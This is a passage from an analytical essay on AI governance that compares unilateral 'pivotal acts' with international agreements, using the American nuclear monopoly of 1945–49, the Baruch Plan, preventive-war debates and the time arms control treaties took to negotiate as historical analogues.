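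Neither result transfers easily to AI. In the single-best-effort case, only the best attempt counts, and a failed attempt to invent a vaccine normally does other countries no harm. A failed pivotal act could kill everyone, so the danger may be too many attempts instead of too few. The optimistic result for weakest links assumes that everyone wants the outcome. A developer who doubts the danger, or expects to win the race safely, will not hold back just because refusing to do so ruins the agreement for others.

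*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI governance is harder than an assurance problem because individually rational choices lead to a result that is worse for everyone. In an assurance problem, no participant gains by being the only one to leave an agreement, so universal restraint is stable as long as each is confident that the others will stay. The paper supports two of its five conditions for its conclusion only with informal arguments, so it remains open whether AI developers mainly need reassurance or would break an agreement even if everyone else kept it.

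### Which parts of AI governance add up

De Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, summarises a review of earlier research that found no single solution to every collective problem with AI, partly because some problems depend mainly on one actor and others need contributions from many. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, find three types of collective problem within AI safety. In their classification, shared standards for safety assessment depend on everyone's combined effort, basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI depends on whoever does the least, and technical breakthroughs depend on the single best effort.

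| Measure | Type | Effect if one major developer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a better safety method | Single best effort | Small, if others find the method and the absent developer adopts it |
| Testing models and reporting accidents | Summed effort | Outsiders know less about one company, but the other reports remain useful |
| Protecting models from theft | Weakest link among companies with similar models | Thieves can go to the least protected company |
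| Slowing AI research for a time | Depends on the absent developer's position | The delay lasts until that developer catches up, or never begins if it is already ahead |
| Banning AI above a dangerous level | Weakest link | The absent developer can still cause the disaster |

A ban can still be useful with one major developer missing, so the last row needs a qualification. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If three of them join an agreement that makes them safe, the risk falls to 19%. But if each has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same agreement lowers the risk only from almost 100% to 99%.

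An agreement can therefore be cumulative while AI is moderately dangerous and become all-or-nothing as AI grows more dangerous. The simple model leaves out this effect. A process that starts late has less time, and the parts it finishes are also worth less.

If the ability to build dangerous AI spreads in the order Belfield expected, a ban will need more participants. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate much. Similarly, a country matters little to a ban on dangerous AI until it can build the technology itself.

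Larger groups are also harder to keep in an agreement. According to Barrett, two countries that agree to cut pollution can each credibly threaten to resume polluting if the other cheats. In a large group, carrying out that threat may hurt the members who comply more than tolerating one cheat would. A ban that needs only two or three governments this year could be much harder to enforce later, if it needs ten by then.

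### Acts that fail or are only partly late

In the model, an act always works if it is on time, although it could fail for many other reasons. If an on-time act has a chance q of working, its score is q × 4/6. That equals the cumulative process's 7/12 when q is 7/8, and the all-or-nothing process's 1/6 when q is 1/4.

A failed act may also cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose an actor is ready after two years, the window is still open, and the cumulative process is two-fifths complete. Letting the process continue gives a 78% chance of avoiding disaster. If a failed act would cause disaster, the actor should wait unless it is more than 78% confident of success.

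A supporter of pivotal acts can fairly reply that processes also fail for reasons other than lateness. Governments may cheat, or their rules may be too weak to control the technology. If an act and a process are equally likely to fail in these ways, the discounts for those risks cancel out. And if the process is all-or-nothing, waiting at year two offers only a 25% chance of success, so an act with even odds would be more likely to succeed. The possibility of failure therefore makes acts look much worse compared with a cumulative process that works, but less so compared with an agreement that needs everyone.

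The model may also underrate acts that miss the deadline. T is when somebody could build uncontrollable AI, and some time may pass before anybody does. If that took a year, an act ready in two years would score 5/6 instead of 4/6. But a process would get the extra year too, and the chance of a five-year all-or-nothing process succeeding would double to 1/3.

An incomplete act might also help, since an actor that cannot stop every competitor might still stop the nearest one, although in Yudkowsky's illustration this would not stop the open-source group. Such an act is an interim measure, but it could make the longer process harder, because governments may refuse to negotiate with a company that has just sabotaged another.

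### Partial rules that backfire

Half-finished processes can do harm too. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary success in slowing AI could make a significant difference, but acknowledges that the costs of some options could outweigh their benefits. One cost is that development moves elsewhere, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". *We're not ready* warns that an attempt to pause AI could produce only a partial pause, with many researchers moving to countries without restrictions. Another kind of partial pause would ban large training runs but let companies keep accumulating hardware and improving their methods.

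Even a summed-effort measure, in which every contribution should add to the total, can fail. Barrett argued in 2006 that the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the emissions of rich countries, might not reduce global emissions at all, even if its members carried it out in full. Limits raise costs for industry in the countries that adopt them, and production can then shift to countries without limits, where its emissions can offset the cuts.

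In the lateness model, if half of the risk that each partial step removes reappears elsewhere until the process is complete, the cumulative process's score falls from 7/12 to 3/8. If all of it reappears, the score falls to 1/6, the same as for an all-or-nothing process.

A similar danger appears in Gan's model of rival countries. If only the leading country restrains its developers, some rules reduce the risk from that country but increase the risk for the world. A monthly limit on risk has this effect because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

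Governments can choose rules that reduce these effects. The ozone treaties restricted trade with countries that stayed out, making it less attractive to move production there. In Gan's model, reserving fixed minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay over the whole period. A follower also slows down when it has less to copy. Gan assumes that a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so it needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. If this assumption about how knowledge spreads is roughly right, restraint by one country could delay AI for about a year before the frontier moves again.

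Partial rules can also create false security. Blomquist and colleagues describe "safety-washing", in which developers present advances in capability as advances in safety and so mislead people about how much has been done. A genuine but modest rule could have a similar effect if politicians treat the problem as solved. Suppose an interim measure postpones T by a year, but the resulting relief also delays the main process by a year. The all-or-nothing process then stays at 1/6, while the cumulative process rises slightly, from 7/12 to 5/8.

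Early rules can lead to stronger ones. According to Blomquist and colleagues, national or regional rules for nuclear power, aviation and food safety came first and later contributed to international standards. After the Three Mile Island accident, for instance, the United States improved its own reactor safety, and those changes later influenced other countries. Regulators in these fields could learn from accidents that did limited damage. AI regulators may also be able to learn from early failures, but they cannot count on it if the first serious accident might leave no chance to correct the rules.

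## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 until the first Soviet nuclear test on 29 August 1949. During that time, American diplomats negotiated over an equivalent of a pivotal process, in which an international authority would take control of nuclear technology before an arms race began. Other Americans, including senior officers, wanted something closer to a pivotal act. They proposed using the bomb, or threatening to use it, to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Neither happened before the Soviet test, which was the deadline for both.

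### From Hiroshima to deadlock

The process began quickly. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how the United States, Britain and Canada agreed in November 1945 on a basis for international control. The Soviet Union joined the effort in December, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out the details.

The American position came from the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (March 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the other consultants behind it thought inspections alone could not stop a country from turning a civilian nuclear programme into a weapons programme. They proposed that a UN authority should own the world's uranium supply and carry out every dangerous activity itself. It would spread its plants among several countries so that none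 would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its information, facilities and bombs in stages, with the bombs last.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch made it tougher before announcing it on 14 June 1946. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period's lessons for AI, the Baruch Plan had three provisions that the Soviet Union was bound to dislike:

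- No country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters.
- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, with no equivalent American disclosure at that point.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban nuclear weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain.

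The Soviet position softened slightly in the autumn. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to documents from his files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In December, the commission endorsed a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it "a dead letter by early 1947".

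The talks continued for almost three years after the plan failed. In March 1947, the Security Council sent the problem back to the commission. In June, Gromyko offered another proposal, which Time described as "cut from old cloth". The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, but the General Assembly pressed it to continue. Negotiators suspended the talks in November 1949, after the Soviet test.

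### Slowness or conflicting interests

Lack of time probably does not explain why the Baruch Plan negotiations failed. The negotiators took less than 17 months to get from Hiroshima to the December 1946 vote on the plan, and the Soviet Union needed another 32 months to test a bomb. The two governments got no closer in that time, and unless their aims had changed, they would probably still have disagreed after five more years. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong post for readers worried about AI, makes it sound as though the negotiators ran out of time, because it describes diplomatic haggling that went on until the Soviet test ended the chance of a deal.

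Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. American support was weak too. Many officials saw the bomb as a substitute for the large army the United States was sending home, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

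The veto dominated the public argument, although it was probably the least important of the disputed points. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, observed that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they chose, even by going to war, regardless of any veto in the Security Council.

The two sides disagreed more seriously about the order of the steps toward disarmament. Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The Baruch Plan required it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs during most of the process. The Soviet plan was just as one-sided, since it would have required the United States to destroy its arsenal within months, before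 anyone knew whether inspections worked.

The Baruch Plan poses a problem for the idea that negotiators can keep an agreement from coming too late by building it from parts that are useful on their own. Each stage of the plan might have made the world somewhat safer, but it would also have shifted the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union. Whichever side made the first concession risked the other walking away.

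Inspection created a similar conflict. The United States wanted enough access to detect a secret weapons programme, while the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would show American bombers where to strike. A US government paper from 1946, published by the Office of the Historian, conceded that no realistic inspection system was yet apparent, but urged officials to keep looking for one because the alternative was an arms race.

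Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012) describes a memo in which Baruch's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, analysed whether the United States should immediately stop making bombs as an interim measure. Production continued, and the negotiations slowed neither country's programme.

The best argument that slowness mattered concerns the period before Hiroshima. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime by discussing the subject with Soviet citizens. Secrecy kept most other people who might have planned for international control from knowing about the bomb. By the time the Acheson–Lilienthal report was ready, news of a Soviet spy ring and a dispute over Soviet troops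 in Iran had already damaged relations. An offer in 1944 would have reached Stalin while the countries were still allies and before the Soviet crash programme began, though he might still have rejected it.

Historians disagree about how much depended on individual leaders. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt would probably have handled the matter differently from Truman, but they note that Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think Truman was at first more cooperative than Roosevelt had been at the end. Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, a successor might have been more accommodating. Historians also dispute Baruch's sincerity. Some emphasise his ego and his wish to protect the United States from Soviet cheating, while others think he designed the plan as propaganda.

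### The arguments for striking first

Several prominent people thought that a forceful act could push through the process that diplomacy was failing to deliver. The philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped that the United States could threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Perkins (1994) distinguishes this conditional threat from advocating an attack, although one listener remembered Russell calling for an attack in a speech. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would accept the Baruch Plan or American atomic bombs would destroy its nuclear facilities.

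Some military leaders also favoured attacking first. In December 1947, the official board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini advised that the United States must be prepared to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these passages of its report for Truman and agreed that he should consider this change in policy, but acknowledged that the decision was political. Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," and attacking first never became official policy.

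Gentile finds that war plans from the period were mainly about winning by destroying Soviet industry, and that striking first fitted easily with that aim. He therefore sees striking first as closer to ordinary military thinking than the historian Russell Weigley did. Weigley argued that the United States adopted a policy of deterrence soon after August 1945.

The United States had far fewer bombs than its planners imagined. In January 1946, one plan assumed 196 when there were about seven. The stockpile reached 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. Secrecy was so tight that even Truman was visibly shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. The military also had trouble assembling and delivering the bombs and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, lacked the forward air bases an atomic offensive required.

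Even a larger arsenal might not have been enough. Planners didn't know where many important Soviet targets were. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of the country's industry and might strengthen its people's will to fight. In response, the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe crudely estimate that millions of Soviets would have died, along with hundreds of thousands or even millions among America's allies.

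The four-year lead therefore gave the United States much less than four years to act effectively. It had too few bombs for most of that period, and by the time it had more than 100, the lead was nearly over.

Limited capability was one of several obstacles to a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war, and many Americans believed that their country should never strike first. Officials also expected alliances and economic aid to contain the Soviet Union, and thought a Soviet bomb was still years away.

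Public support for preventive war began to grow appreciably only after 1950. In August of that year, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, called for willingness to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from command of the Air War College. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb a year earlier. An act can also come too late because people recognise the problem too slowly.

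The official response to the Soviet bomb was NSC-68, a policy report of April 1950. It rejected preventive war and, as Burr (2009) describes, called for massive military spending to offset the bomb's political and military effects.

### How wrong the forecasts were

Almost every American forecast predicted that the monopoly would last longer than it did. The table combines estimates collected in the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). The last estimate is from Burr.

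| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965, if the work was completely secret |
| December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, senator | Perhaps 1947 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 |
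| October 1946 | US intelligence | 1950 to 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 20 September 1949 | CIA | Mid-1953 most likely |

In July 1948, the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most likely need another five years to build an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one less than 14 months later. Analysts made the last forecast in the table three weeks after that test, which they did not yet know about.

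Groves knew more about the American project than anyone, but made some of the worst predictions of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. One reason was that the United States and Britain controlled 97% of the known world supply of uranium through a secret buying programme. Groves also thought Soviet industry was too weak to build a bomb, and did not expect Stalin to put the bomb ahead of civilian needs in a ruined economy. Spies inside the American project also helped the Soviets.

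CIA analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. In 1947, a source at a German chemical plant reported that 30 tons of very pure calcium, which is used to make uranium metal, were being shipped to the Soviet Union each month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. The shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that it did not have enough ore.

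Buying up uranium was the closest the United States came to a unilateral act against the Soviet programme. According to Gordin, it significantly slowed the programme. But uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful, so the purchases could only delay a Soviet bomb. They also misled people who were counting on the delay. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. This confidence made an agreement seem less urgent and weakened the case for an attack.

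### Twenty-one days

The same government had moved much faster in the summer of 1945, when it tested the first nuclear weapon on 16 July and bombed Hiroshima 21 days later.

Officials had made most of the necessary decisions before the test. Henry Stimson, secretary of war at the time, recalled in *Why We Used Atomic Bomb* that the aim had always been "to be the first to produce an atomic weapon and use it". In an April 1945 memo quoted by Makhijani, Groves wrote that the air force had already organised, trained and equipped a special unit. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a committee began choosing targets in late April and had a list of four by late May.

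Officials trusted the Hiroshima bomb without testing its design at full scale. Groves considered that design more certain to work than the implosion bomb, the type later dropped on Nagasaki. The July explosion used an implosion bomb, as Groves reported to Stimson in *The Test*.

The 25 July attack order allowed the military to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman took that authority back on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, and told the cabinet that the atomic bombing would stop, according to The President and the Bomb's *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*. The president's concentrated authority let him stop an act as quickly as he could start one.

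The 21 days between the Trinity test and the bombing of Hiroshima leave out the three and a half years it took to build the bomb, during which the military could prepare to use it. The United States was also already at war with Japan, so using the bomb did not require a decision to start one. Attacking the Soviet Union would have required that decision, and no president made it.

A small group could plan the bombing of Japan in secret, but a treaty to control the bomb needed the cooperation of the Soviet Union, from which the Americans were trying to hide the project. By August 1945, the United States had a plan for using the bomb but no detailed plan for controlling it.

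### Whether this was a missed pivotal act

The argument that the monopoly was a missed opportunity starts with the growth and spread of nuclear weapons that followed. The number of weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964. Russell argued that a war between two nuclear powers was inevitable and would be far worse than a war fought while only one side had the bomb. On that view, the United States wasted its only chance to prevent such a war. Zaidi and Dafoe include a successful strike, or some other way of coercing the Soviet Union, among the few remote possibilities that might have led to international control. They also think a strike could have become a realistic option with better intelligence and greater alarm about the Soviet programme.

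But a successful strike would probably only have delayed the problem, because the Soviet Union could have rebuilt its facilities and other countries could still have developed bombs. To make the result last, the United States would have had to occupy or inspect much of the world, or persuade other governments to help. It had already sent much of its army home, and in January 1951 an official paper estimated American military strength at a tenth of the Soviet Union's. The act would still have depended on a process that nobody had completed.

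The disaster that a strike was supposed to prevent has also not happened. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas a preventive war would have killed huge numbers of people at once. Supporters of a strike could reply that the world has been lucky, and that eighty years without nuclear war doesn't prove the risk was small. But the Soviet test did not make catastrophe almost certain, as Yudkowsky believes the spread of superhuman AI would. The monopoly is therefore better evidence about why the side that is ahead may fail to act than about whether it should act.

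### Limits of the comparison with AI

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case, that a different shock could have changed its outcome, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. They also list many differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies lead AI development. Nuclear tests and supply chains are easier to monitor. Hiroshima showed everyone the danger, but there might be no such warning about AI before governments have to act.

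Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in that a country able to retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from having more of them, which makes limits easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop being useful. However, they considered great-power relations in 2021 much less zero-sum than US-Soviet relations in the 1940s, which would make agreement easier now.

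Writers who want international control of AI have drawn different lessons from the Baruch Plan. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends designing AI agreements to make giving it up easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has much weaker powers than Baruch had proposed, fits that suggestion, but it was founded in 1957, eight years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

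The forecasting problem is probably worse for AI. Gordin points out that American analysts in the 1940s had only one rival to watch and were predicting a technology their own country had already built. AI forecasters have to follow several secretive companies and disagree about what they are trying to predict.

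## How long arms control and emergency treaties have taken

The Baruch Plan failed while there were still years left to reach an agreement, so it doesn't show how long one takes when the parties are willing. Later arms control treaties are better evidence, although dating the first serious proposal for each is partly a matter of judgement, because governments often suggest an idea for years before anyone acts on it.

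| Treaty | First serious proposal | Talks opened | Signed, or opened for signature | In force | Proposal to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (no nuclear tests except underground) | May 1955 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 8 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (no new nuclear-armed states) | 1958 | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 11 years |
| SALT I (US and Soviet missiles and missile defences) | January 1967 | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | Nearly 6 years |
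| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 6½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972 | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 25 years |
| START I (US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | May 1982 | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12½ years |
| New START (successor to START I) | April 2009 | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | Under 2 years |
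| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (no nuclear tests at all) | May 1955 | January 1994 | September 1996 | Never | Over 71 years so far |

In six of the eight cases, less than five years passed between the opening of talks and signature, which broadly supports Belfield's claim about how quickly states can agree. But only New START went from proposal to entry into force in under five years, and only it would have fitted into the several months to two years that recent forecasts suggest for AI. New START had a predecessor, which an AI treaty would not. It replaced START I, which was about to expire, so the two governments already had shared definitions, trained inspectors and 15 years' practice at checking each other's missiles.

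Some of the longer timelines include periods when no talks were held. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the SALT talks by more than a year. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the nine years of START I talks as intermittent. Those talks stopped completely between December 1983 and March 1985.

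How long a treaty takes to enter into force after signature depends partly on how many ratifications its negotiators required. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed three and took two months, while the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 and took more than four years. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 listed countries, so any of them can block it. It is not in force, but it may have had some effect, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after it opened for signature.

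### Ten days in Moscow

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following July, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that this took ten days, while the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports 12 days.

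The United States and the Soviet Union argued about a test ban for eight years before signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The Soviet Union first proposed a ban in May 1955, but the United States was bound to reject the plan because it would also have closed all foreign military bases. Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957, on conditions that the Soviet Union was just as certain to reject.

Progress began with a temporary halt to testing. In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. That summer, an international conference of experts studied how to detect violations. It concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The day after the experts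 finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year. The three countries began talks on 31 October and went almost three years without a full-scale test.

The talks stalled over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union expected them to spy. New American data, which later proved wrong, then hardened the disagreement by suggesting that detection was more difficult than the experts had thought.

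The two sides still moved closer on the number of inspections. American officials first asked for 20 a year. Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, and by the end of 1962 Khrushchev was offering two or three. The sides were only a few visits apart, but they had not agreed on how the inspectors would work.

The interim pause in nuclear testing collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests. The United States followed within weeks. Burr and Montford put the two countries' combined total for 1961 and 1962 at more than 200 tests. Negotiators had not finished a treaty in the nearly three years the pause lasted.

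Negotiators could move quickly in July 1963 because they left out underground tests. Countries could detect the other kinds from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The United States had already proposed such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. A note in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (Harriman, 1963) records that Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, insisted on presenting Khrushchev with a draft dated 27 August 1962. That was seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis.

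According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections on 15 July, and Harriman and his British colleague said they would settle for the limited ban. Three days later, Harriman and Fisher reported on the negotiations article by article in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, using the August draft as their reference.

The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to sign, but Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban until late spring 1963. Burr and Montford say that secret messages between the leaders, followed by a conciliatory speech from Kennedy in June, broke the deadlock. The crisis did not solve the inspection problem either. A similar limited ban had been available since 1959, so the last four years of delay are better evidence of unwillingness than of slow diplomacy.

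The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which was its main purpose. But to win the support of his military chiefs, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. Kimball and Boese add that ending the most visible tests reduced public pressure for a complete ban. The quickly agreed partial ban may therefore have delayed the complete one, which took negotiators another 33 years to finish.

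### Six months after Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, and Swedish monitors detected the material before the Soviet government had told other countries about the accident. On 21 May, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to have government experts draft two treaties, one requiring states to report accidents that might affect other countries and the other organising emergency help.

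Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and completed both drafts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted the treaties in September, five months after the accident. The reporting treaty entered into force on 27 October, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

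The drafters had designed the reporting treaty to enter into force quickly. It would take effect 30 days after three states accepted it, and a state could accept it by signing, without ratifying it later. States could also apply it provisionally before then.

Governments had been working on nuclear emergency cooperation for two decades before Chernobyl. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) reports that governments tried to draft an agreement on emergency assistance in the 1960s but gave it up as unattainable. They returned to the idea after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but expected a binding treaty to take too long and settled for voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985.

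The two conventions also required little of their members, since a country can promise to report an accident without changing how it builds or runs a reactor. Rules for preventing accidents took much longer. Detailed calls for an international safety regime came only in 1991. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. It covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, and it relies on members reviewing each other's reports rather than on penalties. It took until 2005 for every country with a working nuclear power plant to join.

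A duty to report AI accidents would resemble the treaties that took six months, while a treaty limiting what companies may build would be more like the safety convention, and its members would have to give up more.

### Cuts without a treaty

The fastest large reductions in nuclear weapons came from announcements by national leaders, not from a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw many of its shorter-range nuclear weapons and take its bombers off alert, and he challenged the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Bush had telephoned Gorbachev beforehand, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Gorbachev announced matching cuts eight days later, on 5 October. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* describes further announcements by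 Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, in January 1992.

Some of the measures took effect almost immediately. Koch's longer study of the same title (2012) describes bomber crews at 11 American bases taxiing their aircraft away from the alert areas. By the end of that day, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, although that period began before the announcement. START I, which Bush and Gorbachev had signed eight weeks before the announcement, did not enter into force until December 1994.

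This route skips negotiation, adoption and entry into force. Sokov and Potter (2018) point out that a government can take it without asking its legislature. The drawback, Corin explains in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, is that the promises were not legally binding and nobody could verify them.

The National Security Archive (2016) found that even Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, both governments also had reason to fear that the Soviet government would lose control of its weapons as the country broke up. Each side kept thousands of long-range warheads, so neither would have been defenceless if the other had cheated.

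AI companies could announce reciprocal pauses as quickly, and governments could do so wherever they already have the power to stop their own developers. But a participant that thinks a few months' lead will decide the race has much more to lose from trusting a rival than Bush or Gorbachev did. Reciprocal pauses would therefore work best as an interim measure, followed by verification before either side had gained much by cheating.

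### What lengthens negotiations

In a study of 88 regional trade agreements, *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose found that negotiations lasted longer when more countries took part and when they came from different regions. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* links deeper commitments to longer negotiations and longer ratification. A late trade agreement costs money but rarely leads to deaths, so the effects may differ in size for AI treaties. They probably run in the same direction, because a treaty that covers many countries and demands a lot of them gives governments more to argue about at home and abroad.

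Who starts the process may matter too. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli 2011) studied 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. If governments treat AI as a security matter, the finding slightly favours a proposal from Washington or Beijing over one from the United Nations.

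Agreements with an expiry date seem to be much faster to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Those without a time limit had taken twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. A government has less reason to hold out for perfect terms if it can reopen them in five years, which is how long the SALT I limits on missiles were meant to last. But governments may also choose short-term agreements for subjects that are easier to settle, so adding an expiry date to a difficult treaty might not halve the time it takes.

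*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed term for an AI agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. Finke warns that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the term preparing to speed up afterwards. A short agreement might therefore start sooner but create a more dangerous race when it ends.

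Requiring unanimity may also cause delay. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which each participant can commit in advance to a minimum share of the benefits. This can cause wasteful delay when everyone must consent. Requiring all but one to consent removes the problem, because no single participant can hold out for more. That would help with a measure that still works if one country stays out, but not with one that a single holdout could defeat, such as a ban on dangerous AI.

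The test ban provides the best evidence on verification. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* attributes the length of the eight-year effort partly to technical problems of verification, along with deep differences over security and changes in Cold War tensions. The agreement reached in ten days avoided the verification problem by covering only tests that countries could detect from their own territory or from space. A similar shortcut for AI would depend on how much governments can learn about data centres without entering them.

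Samples of signed treaties leave out negotiations that never produced one. The table omits the Baruch Plan and the 1960s attempt at a nuclear assistance agreement. Moser and Rose wrote that the Doha round of world trade talks had been going on for more than a decade with no end in sight. Including such cases would make typical negotiations look longer, and some of the durations would be only minimums. Test ban negotiations produced a partial ban after eight years, but the complete ban that negotiators originally wanted is still unfinished after 71, so the measured duration depends heavily on which ban is counted.

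### Whether a crisis would speed up an AI agreement

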